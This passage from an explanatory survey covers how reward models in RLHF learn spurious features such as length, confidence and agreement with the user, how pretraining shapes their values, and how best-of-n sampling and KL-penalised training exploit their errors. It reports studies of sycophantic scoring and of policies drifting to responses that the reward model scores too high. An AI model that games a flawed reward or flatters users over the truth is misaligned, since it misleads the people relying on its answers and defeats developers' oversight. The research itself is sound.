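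### Why one predictive feature wins over another

When two features predict the preferences about equally well, chance can decide which one a reward model learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recorded runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success well, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

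Chen and colleagues ran the standard method five times on each task with different random seeds. Its performance depended mainly on how many of the five runs learned a reward that favoured the spurious feature. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned the goal and others didn't.

But neural networks also have consistent biases, such as simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the simpler of two patterns that predict the same labels. This may explain the feeding error, since d is a straight line, while −|d| changes direction at the mouth.

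How simple a pattern is for a pretrained language model depends on what the model already represents. Researchers call a feature extractable if a classifier can easily learn to detect it from the model's internal states. They measure this by the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels using such a classifier, and fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether this predicts what a language model learns. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. At first, every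 training prompt had both features or neither. The researchers then added counterexamples, such as a prompt with a low rating and the word "review", and recorded how many the model needed to handle such prompts correctly.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for the spurious feature divided by bits for the target | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
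| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The harder the target was to extract compared with the spurious feature, the more counterexamples the model needed. The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles reversed. The model learned to use the hyphen without any counterexamples when the hyphen was the target, but was very hard to stop from using the hyphen when the target was the number of spaces.

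The last row probably overstates what the model learned. With 50% counterexamples, the reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues think that the model had stopped using the target feature and was writing negative text whatever the prompt, which is correct for the counterexamples. Results were also mixed on prompts that contained only the target feature, and training included no such prompts.

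These experiments trained policies, not reward models. But Cruz and colleagues were following up 2021 work by Lovering and colleagues that found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Reward models learn in much the same way, so the result probably carries over. Length is probably easier to extract than accuracy, so a few comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones may not be enough to change what the reward model learns.

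### Which comparisons change the reward model most

Some comparisons also have more influence on training than others. In a language reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state, h. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that when such a model trains on one pair with the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient for the last layer's weights has size

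[1 − P(chosen preferred to rejected)] × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

The first factor is the model's error on the pair. The second is the distance between the internal states for the two answers, which does not depend on whether the model ranked them correctly. The formula is exact for the last layer. For the rest of the network, a similar expression gives an upper limit if the internal states respond smoothly to changes in the weights.

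Suppose two answers are 10 units apart and the model ranks them correctly, with a reward difference of 1. It gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.73, so the gradient for the last layer has size 0.27 × 10 = 2.7. Now suppose two other answers are 1 unit apart and the model ranks them wrongly, with a difference of −1. The gradient has size 0.73 × 1 = 0.73. The correctly ranked pair therefore produces a gradient almost four times as large as the wrongly ranked pair does.

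Xie and colleagues measured these distances on RewardBench, a set of comparisons for testing reward models. The distances and gradients were smallest for reasoning questions, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a single step. They were much larger for safety questions, where one answer might refuse a harmful request and the other comply.

To test whether the distance affects what models learn, the researchers weighted each pair's loss in inverse proportion to its distance. They tried this with two base models and two sets of preference data. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations, and accuracy in the other categories changed by no more than about 2.5 points. The base models had only 2 and 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger reward models is uncertain.

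This could make reward models rely more on surface features. If two solutions are almost identical except that one contains a mistake, they have about the same length and style, so a judge's choice between them is good evidence that accuracy matters. Such pairs tend to have the least influence on training. Pairs of very different answers have more influence, but they usually differ in many ways at once, so they are weaker evidence of which difference the judge cared about. A reward model could therefore learn little from the comparisons that separate accuracy from style, even if the data set includes them. This is an inference from the formula, since the accuracy tests don't measure how much a reward model relies on length or style.

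### Length, confidence and agreement in language reward models

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) documented a bias towards long answers in training from human feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) reported that reward models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. Developers have since tried to remove such biases, particularly the length bias, by choosing their preference data more carefully.

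Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how far this has worked. They examined four recent reward models, three from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI, along with a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa. One of the recent models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

| Reward model | Scores a concise correct answer above a wrong one | Scores a padded correct answer above a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt | Scores a user's wrong answer above the correct one |
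|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 points | 31% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 points | 58% |

For each school maths problem in the length test, the researchers took a correct solution and a wrong one of similar length, then asked a language model to rewrite the correct solution at two or three times the length. The older reward model did no better than chance on the original solutions, but usually chose the correct one after it was lengthened. Lengthening the correct solution instead made the recent models more likely to score the wrong one above it. Fein and colleagues think that efforts to remove the old bias towards longer answers went too far.

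Judges may well dislike padding, so a reward model that scores a concise correct solution above a padded one could be following their preferences. Judges seem less likely to knowingly prefer a wrong solution to a wordy correct one, although they might choose the wrong one if they missed the mistake. Fein and colleagues didn't test human judges on the same pairs, so we can't tell from their results how much of the length penalty came from the preferences.

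The penalty also seems to matter less for ordinary answers. When the researchers generated 64 solutions to each maths problem without asking for padding, the correlation between length and reward within a problem was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the recent models and 0.30 for the older one.

To test for a bias towards confidence, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models became less accurate when the correct answer began this way. A small penalty for doubt isn't necessarily a mistake when the answer is correct, since judges could reasonably prefer a direct answer to a hesitant one. But the models mostly penalised doubt in wrong answers too, where it is helpful. On maths questions, when the same wrong answer appeared with and without the phrase, the four recent models scored the doubtful version higher less than 6% of the time. However,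 the AllenAI model favoured the doubtful version on one set of general-knowledge questions.

The training data might explain this even if no judge dislikes honesty. If answers that express doubt are wrong more often than others, a penalty for doubt will predict the judges' choices fairly well. Separating the effect of doubt from that of error would require pairs of equally wrong answers in which only one admits doubt, and such pairs may be rare.

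To test the effect of agreement, the researchers added a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is 12". They used only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time. In those cases, the suggestion outweighed the evidence for the correct answer. The judges who labelled the data may also have preferred wrong answers that agreed with the user, or they may have chosen agreeable answers that happened to be correct. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

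The judges' values are less likely to explain another of the biases. All five reward models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in some positions in a list than in others. The older model favoured the last option, while the recent ones tended to favour the first. People have little reason to care where the right answer is listed, so the bias probably comes from the learner or from a pattern in its data.

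Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the output of particular language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text that resembled one Qwen model's output, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because judges may have liked that model's answers.

Comparing the Skywork models partly separates the judges' influence from the learner's, because the models share a training pipeline but started from different language models. Padding lowered accuracy by 14 points in the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and by 7.5 points in the Llama model of the same size. When the user's suggestion was wrong, the Qwen model chose the wrong answer 24% of the time and the Llama model 31%. The preference data alone can't explain these differences, but it could explain what the models have in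 common, such as the penalty for padding.

### Removing a bias after training

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining the reward models. For length, they averaged the final internal states for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones and scaled the result to get a direction p of length 1. Before the last layer computes the score, they replace each internal state h with

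h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. If the reward model represents length mainly along this one direction, its score can then no longer depend much on length.

This worked well for some biases. The AllenAI model's accuracy with padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the larger Qwen model's rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork's Llama model improved by only 2 points, which could be chance. Accuracy with concise answers hardly changed in the recent models. The older model's accuracy with padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its score on concise ones. It had seemed good at recognising padded correct solutions almost entirely because it preferred longer answers.

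A similar correction for expressions of doubt reduced the average loss of accuracy from 23 points to roughly zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the doubt correction. In best-of-n sampling with 64 solutions to each maths problem, correcting for length raised the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from the older model. Correcting the recent models made almost no difference, which fits with the weak effect of length on ordinary answers.

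Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, and checked whether a reward model favoured high confidence more often on questions it could answer correctly. For the larger Qwen model, the correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after a full correction. For Skywork's Llama model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. The Llama model's response to stated confidence had partly reflected whether the answer was right, and the correction removed this along with the bias. A half-strength correction left its correlation unchanged.

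The method failed to correct for agreement with the user. On a broad set of reasoning tasks, it reduced how often the larger Qwen model accepted a user's wrong answer, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced how often the model accepted a user's correct answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the AllenAI model, the correction raised agreement with wrong answers on maths questions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

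A bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to remove than a bias towards length because agreement is sometimes good evidence that an answer is correct. Users are often right, so even a judge who values only accuracy would tend to choose an answer that matches the user's suggestion. The reward model needs to use the suggestion when it has no better information and ignore it when it does. Fein and colleagues found no single direction in the model's internal states that separates these two cases.

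## How much does the pretrained language model decide what a reward model values?

Skywork's Qwen and Llama reward models shared a training pipeline but differed in the strength of their biases. They started from different pretrained language models, which had already learned from far more text than any preference data set contains.

In the two-weight example, the weights at the start of training acted like the centre of a prior. A pretrained model's weights should act similarly. But nobody chose them with reward functions in mind, and researchers can only find out by experiment which reward functions they favour.

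### How pretraining can act as a prior

Pretraining affects which answers a reward model represents as similar, and therefore which rewards tend to rise and fall together during training. It doesn't by itself determine which answers are good or bad. The extra layer that produces the score usually starts with random weights, so if a developer swapped all the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, the learned rewards would reverse.

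Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*. For a given prompt, they treat the reward function as a random draw from the functions that fine-tuning the pretrained model could produce. They link two answers if knowing the reward of one reduces the uncertainty about the other's by more than a set amount. Each human comparison adds another link.

A learner predicts which of two unjudged answers people would prefer by following a path of links between them. The path might go from the first answer to a similar one that people have judged, through a comparison to another judged answer, and then to the second unjudged answer, which is similar to that one. Each link adds variance to the prediction. If the two similarity links add 0.2 each and the comparison adds 1, the total is 1.4. Qiu and colleagues take the path with the least variance for each pair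 of answers, and average that variance over all pairs to measure how well a data set generalises.

These prior correlations can determine whether the learner favours accuracy or length. Suppose rewards are Gaussian with equal means and variances, and the rewards of two answers have a correlation of 0.8 if both are correct or both are wrong, 0.2 if they have the same length, and zero if they share neither property. If the comparisons show that a long correct answer has a reward 2 higher than a short wrong one, the learner predicts that a short correct answer will have a reward 1.2 higher than a long wrong one. If the 0.8 and 0.2 are swapped, it predicts a reward 1.2 lower. If both are 0.5, it predicts equal rewards.

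Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows without limit, the learned reward differences approach those of an idealised human. In their account, pretraining matters only while data are limited. But the proof assumes, roughly, that the comparisons cover the whole space of answers, which the ten thousand pairs in which accuracy and length rise together don't do. They also treat a trained reward model as an almost ideal reasoner that combines all the links correctly. Gradient descent fell well short of that when it needed more than 8,000 steps to respond to a few informative pairs. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure the links inside a real language model, so their account explains how pretraining could select a reward function but not how strongly it does.

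### Same preferences, different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect by pretraining the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs used the same settings and the same collection of web text, and differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text that the model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

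All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. To see whether they would also pick the same responses in use, the researchers took 16 responses to each prompt and checked how often two reward models ranked the same response first. They did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

| Task and size of reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs, with standard deviation | Same best-of-16 choice, different pretraining runs | Same best-of-16 choice, same pretraining run |
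|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 45% | 70% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 40% | 57% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 41% | 62% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 44% | 55% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. Their choices still matched much more often than the 6% expected from random choice. Reward models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed less often, but still in 30% to 45% of cases.

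This is an example of underspecification, where equally accurate models from one training pipeline behave differently on new kinds of input. Underspecification also makes a reward model's scores too high for the outputs it selects. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points above the average summary. The improvement was 1.96 points when measured by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the original score, when measured by reward models from different runs.

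The reward models' scores differed more after a policy was trained on one of them with reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The policy had moved towards answers that this particular reward model scored highly.

### What averaging over pretraining runs can fix

If each reward model makes its own mistakes, combining several should cancel some of them out. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, after fixing the arbitrary constant for each prompt so that the scores were comparable. In some ensembles, all five came from one pretraining run, and in others each came from a different run. The table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-n sampling beat an ordinary response from the same policy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model.

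| Reward used to choose the response | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model had learned from the same preferences as the smaller ones and might share their errors, so the researchers also asked PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't seen those preferences, to compare the responses. Ensembles again did better than single reward models by its judgements. Varying the pretraining gave a further significant gain on summaries, but the difference on assistant replies could have been due to chance.

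Building an ensemble from reward models with different pretraining mattered much more when reinforcement learning moved the policy a long way. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty of 0.025, the larger judge gave the policy for assistant replies an average score of −0.35 when it was trained on one reward model, 0.04 with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 1.22 with an ensemble from five runs. When the penalty was four times as strong, the three scores were almost equal, at 1.43, 1.50 and 1.51.

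However, an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. In the preference data for assistant replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members. On the summary task, training on the ensemble doubled the average summary length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In a third task, which rewarded summaries for agreeing with a news article, every member pushed the policy towards short summaries with few numbers, which leave less room for error but are also less informative.

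Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty fairly well when two answers are close in quality, but not when an answer is far from anything in the training data. In the second case, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. That isn't surprising, since the five members had the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference data. For the same reason, we can't tell from their agreement which of these caused a shared error. The preference data alone are unlikely to have caused the error with lists, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

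Comparing random seeds can show that pretraining affects the reward, but the differences between seeds follow no pattern. Other experiments test whether reward models consistently give higher scores to whatever the pretraining text made familiar.

### Do reward models favour predictable text?

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of data sets they had built. In each test, the reward model had to choose which of two responses followed the instruction better. Their main base model was LLaMA-30B, Meta's language model with about 30 billion parameters.

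Some results seemed to show that the reward model had learned the general idea of following instructions. After training on Python problems, it chose the right answer to 84% of questions about US history, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on ordinary Python also carried over almost completely to problems in a version of the language with altered rules.

The researchers then designed tests in which following the instruction and writing like a typical person lead to different responses. In a simplified version of one test, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that anyone who uses them will receive $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often favoured the response that didn't follow the instruction. They also favoured correct answers when the instruction asked for incorrect ones, and responses that repeated common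 human misconceptions.

Ordinary instructions don't distinguish a reward for following the instruction from a reward for writing what an agreeable, knowledgeable person would write. Both fit the training data, just as accuracy and length both fit the ten thousand pairs.

Clymer and colleagues compared the trained reward model with a rule that uses no preference data and picks the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one the base language model predicts better. The reward model tended to do well on the same test sets as the rule, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies. It agreed with the rule on 70% of test examples, more often than it chose the correct response (66%). If its mistakes had been unrelated to the rule's, the two could have agreed on at most 66% of examples, however accurate the rule was.

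The researchers considered three explanations for this overlap:

- The rule may do well wherever the base model is capable of the task, in which case the reward model would do well there too. But after training on examples from the test sets themselves, the model could do nearly all of the tasks, and this measure of capability hardly correlated with how well the reward model generalised (less than 0.07).
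- Low perplexity may be a spurious feature. On the training data, the rule picked the preferred response 78% of the time for broad changes of topic or format and 67% of the time for the tests aimed at specific failures, so a reward model could have learned to rely on it. In that case, reward models should follow the rule more closely when it works better on their training data. They did so only slightly, with a correlation of 0.2.
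- Features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, may be more prominent in the model's internal states. The reward model would then learn to use those features, which also make text predictable. Clymer and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as weak.

The third explanation best fits what Cruz and colleagues found about extractable features, but the main reason for keeping it here is that the other two did badly. A direct test would change how common a feature is in the pretraining text and check whether the reward changes.

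Larger base models generalised better across broad changes of topic and format, but on average they did no better on the tests aimed at specific failures. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the low-perplexity rule.

In most of the cases that Clymer and colleagues tried, replacing about 1% of the training examples (6 out of 650) with examples like those in the test completely changed the result for the better. An exception was a training set in which every preferred response was shorter than its alternative. The test set reversed this, and the reward model still favoured short responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the test set. Its training loss was almost zero by then, and the researchers suggest that it may have memorised the exceptions before unlearning the rule about length.

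The way a developer uses the pretrained model matters too. On the 15 hardest pairs of data sets, standard fine-tuning beat the low-perplexity rule by 4 points, out of a possible 48 or so. A method that kept the base model's weights fixed and scored responses along a single direction in its internal states beat the rule by 12 points. This method was less accurate on familiar data, at 86% against 94%, and it scored at or only slightly above chance on 6 of the 15 pairs.

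### Scoring every possible one-word answer

The GENIES tests measure whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search to find out what a reward model scores highest overall. The researchers gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored each of the roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary as the answer.

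They did this for ten public reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. All ten had started from either Gemma, Google's family of language models, or Llama, Meta's family. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "freedom".

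Across all ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for a substantial share, 27%, of the variation in how differently any two ranked the tokens. Some of this could be an effect of model size, because three of the four Gemma reward models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama ones had more than 8 billion.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. They used psychologists' lists of words for two broad kinds of human concern. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". They also wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

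When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma ones did. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that scored certain words highly in any context would rank them highly for both prompts. The effect was medium-sized by the usual standards in psychology.

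These leanings are relative, since both the Gemma and the Llama reward models had more words about relationships (communion) than about individual goals (agency) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers also compared words for five moral concerns. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, while Gemma reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, reward models built on the same base model ranked the words higher under both prompts, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly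 than a difference in values.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If the leanings came from the base models, they should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models gave to agency and communion words as answers to the same prompts. They found the same difference, including the reversal when the prompts asked for the worst thing, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

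They then asked which reward function would turn one of these language models into the other. As in direct preference optimisation, it depends on the ratio of the new output probabilities, π₂, to the old ones, π₁:

r(x, y) = β log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and c(x) is again a constant for each prompt.

This formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, the logarithm of the ratio is 9.2. If another's rises from 10% to 50%, the logarithm is only 1.6, although only this second change affects what users see. The researchers therefore multiplied each logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. The first token then scores almost zero and the second 0.48. To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to give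 answers such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered the ten words they had promoted.

They applied it to the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between larger and smaller members of the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

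This is good evidence that the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model. It doesn't show which part of pretraining produced it, because Gemma and Llama differ in architecture, tokeniser and training text.

It is also unclear how a base model's probabilities would carry over into rewards when the final layer starts with random weights. One possibility, in line with the formal account above, is that the reward model learns from the comparisons to score typical good answers highly. If the base model represents "love" as a typical good answer, the reward model would then score it highly too. Christian and colleagues say that researchers will need to examine the models' internal workings to find out.

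### How many comparisons does it take to close the gap?

The public reward models differed in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They used the same preference data and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from a separate collection.

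In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the first measurement, after 1,000 training steps, and narrowed with further training on the preferences. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model did the opposite, raising its scores for words such as "families" and lowering them for words such as "decision". But a gap remained when the word rankings stabilised, about a third of the way through training.

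The gap between Llama and Gemma depended on the number of comparisons, but little on which collection they came from. With about 100,000 comparisons, it nearly disappeared. Larger data sets also meant more training steps, since each run went through its data twice. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the smaller gap, because the Skywork gap had stopped narrowing long before training ended.

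The same amount of data wasn't enough for every base model. In an exploratory test, the researchers repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The Qwen reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one, and if anything the gap widened during training on the Skywork data. The gap remained after 106,000 comparisons, so 100,000 was enough for only one of the three pairs of base models.

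The researchers also found a large gap between a public pair of Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, the developers of these models had added a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. The gap therefore suggests that a regulariser designed to improve generalisation can strengthen the influence of pretraining, but it doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons are too few to overcome that influence in ordinary training.

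Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training can't readily overcome the value biases of pretraining. Their results for Llama and Gemma seem to support a weaker claim, since a data set of a size developers can easily obtain removed most of the difference. Their results for Qwen support the stronger claim, but come from a single small model. Because they measured only two kinds of value, they point out that 100,000 comparisons might not be enough to correct many kinds of bias at once.

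Closing the gap also wouldn't guarantee that the reward models had learned the intended objective, because two models that agree could share a bias, as the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did. The experiment shows that the base model influences the reward, but it had no record of how highly the judges themselves valued love or freedom, so it can't show which reward model was closer to what people wanted.

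Christian and colleagues report that Murthy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tracked how language models trade off values during training from human feedback. Differences due to the choice of base model were largest at the start and narrowed during training, but did not disappear.

### From single words to whole answers

Scoring single words lets researchers check every possible answer instead of a sample. But people rarely ask for one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, and preference data sets probably contain few such comparisons. The test therefore examines reward models where their training data provide little guidance and pretraining should matter most. The base model may have much less influence on everyday questions, which the comparisons cover well.

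Using an approximate search, the 2025 study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, such as sequences of two or nine tokens. Neither study trained policies on the Gemma and Llama reward models to see whether the policies' ordinary answers would differ in the same way. If they did, pretraining could affect the finished system both through the reward and through the KL penalty, which holds the policy close to its own pretrained starting point.

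*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some evidence from full-length answers that the base model influences a reward model's preferences. Reward models ranked the output of their own base model, or of a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. Training data also mattered, and reward models trained on preferences from Tulu, a family of open models, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's preferences did. But the effect of the base model remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The base model can't be the only reason reward models favour a particular style, since Fein and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models also gave higher scores to text resembling Qwen's.

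A base model's limitations may matter more than its leaning towards familiar text, which could be harmless if the answers are equally good. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models that started from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The larger ones were more accurate, while the smaller ones tended to focus on a response's style rather than its overall quality. If a base model can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one, the reward model built on it has to fit the judges' choices using some other feature, and style is usually available.

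Choosing a base model that is newer or better at solving problems isn't a reliable solution. In the same experiments, reward models built on Qwen3 reasoning models consistently did worse than those built on Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The researchers suspected a mismatch between their preference data and the way Qwen3 reasons before it answers.

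## Why can a reward model pass its tests and still lead training astray?

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data, so an error on a rare kind of response hardly affects the test result. But when a developer uses the model to select responses or train a policy, the highest-scoring responses matter most, and these include any that the model scores much too high.

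### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a language model has 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt. For 999 of them, the true reward and the learned reward are both 1. The remaining response has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 10. The mean error is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Only 0.2% of random pairs include the bad response, so a test with 500 pairs has a 37% chance of missing it.

Best-of-n sampling returns the bad response whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the optimal policy

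π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

so the bad response gains a factor of exp(9/β) over each of the others. That is about 8,100 when β is 1, but only 20 when β is 3.

| How the developer uses the reward | Probability of the bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| Best of 64 | 6% | 0.94 |
| Best of 1,024 | 64% | 0.36 |
| KL-penalised training, β = 3 | 2% | 0.98 |
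| KL-penalised training, β = 1 | 89% | 0.11 |

In the last row, the average learned reward rises from about 1 to 9, so a developer who watched only that number would think training had gone very well.

The size of the overestimate matters too. If the bad response had a learned reward of 2, training with β = 1 would give it a probability of only 0.3%. But best-of-n sampling would do as badly as before, because it uses only the ranking.

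A large average error can also be harmless, for example when every score is too high by the same constant. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), errors matter when they favour bad behaviour over good.

### What a small average error guarantees

A low enough error guarantees a good policy if the test covers every response. Let ε be the average error and p the probability of the least likely response. Each response contributes at least p times its error to the average, so no response's error can exceed ε/p. By the same reasoning, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response has a true reward at most ε/p below that of the best policy.

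In the example, the limit on the loss, ε/p, is 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is uninformative when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. An average error of 0.0001 would lower the limit to 0.1. But a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 10^500 possible 100-token answers, most with a tiny probability, so no achievable average error would be low enough to give a useful limit.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a more useful guarantee, which depends on how well the data cover one particular policy. They measure this with a coverage coefficient C, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. In simplified form, the result is

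average error on π's responses ≤ √(C × mean squared error on π_ref's responses)

The policy trained with β = 1 has a C of about 793, and the mean squared error is 0.1, so the limit is 8.9. The actual error is also 8.9, since the policy gives the bad response 89% of the time and that response's score is 10 too high. With β = 3, C is 1.35 and the limit falls to 0.37.

The β = 1 policy has a KL divergence of only 5.8, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself. A policy can therefore stay fairly close to its starting point by this measure while mostly giving responses that the reward model has hardly been tested on.

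### Why a KL penalty can't choose a better reward

Huang and colleagues also give an example in which two reward functions fit the data equally well. The starting model gives a familiar response half the time, and both functions assign it a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses, A and B, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One function assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, and the other does the reverse. Both assign 0 to every other response.

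With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither A nor B. In that case, inductive bias determines which of the two functions the learner returns. Suppose A is the better response but the learner returns the function that favours B. The table shows what the optimal policy does under each function.

| KL penalty weight | Learner returns the wrong function | Learner returns the correct function |
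|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 96% B, 4% familiar response | 96% A, 4% familiar response |
| β = 0.1 | 13% B, 87% familiar response | 13% A, 87% familiar response |

The penalty works the same way whichever of the two functions the learner has returned, so it doesn't show the developer which one that is. A stronger penalty gives more protection from the wrong function, but also gives up more of the benefit of the right one.

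### How reward networks extrapolate

Many neural networks, particularly in robotics, use ReLU units, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so as its input moves in a straight line, its output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, then at a new constant rate. Because the network has a finite number of units, any line leading away from the training data has a last switch. Beyond it, the predicted reward keeps rising or falling at the same rate without limit, unless that rate is zero.

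Suppose the true reward for a robot moving at x metres per second is x up to a speed of 3 and 6 − x above that. A network can represent this exactly as

max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 3)

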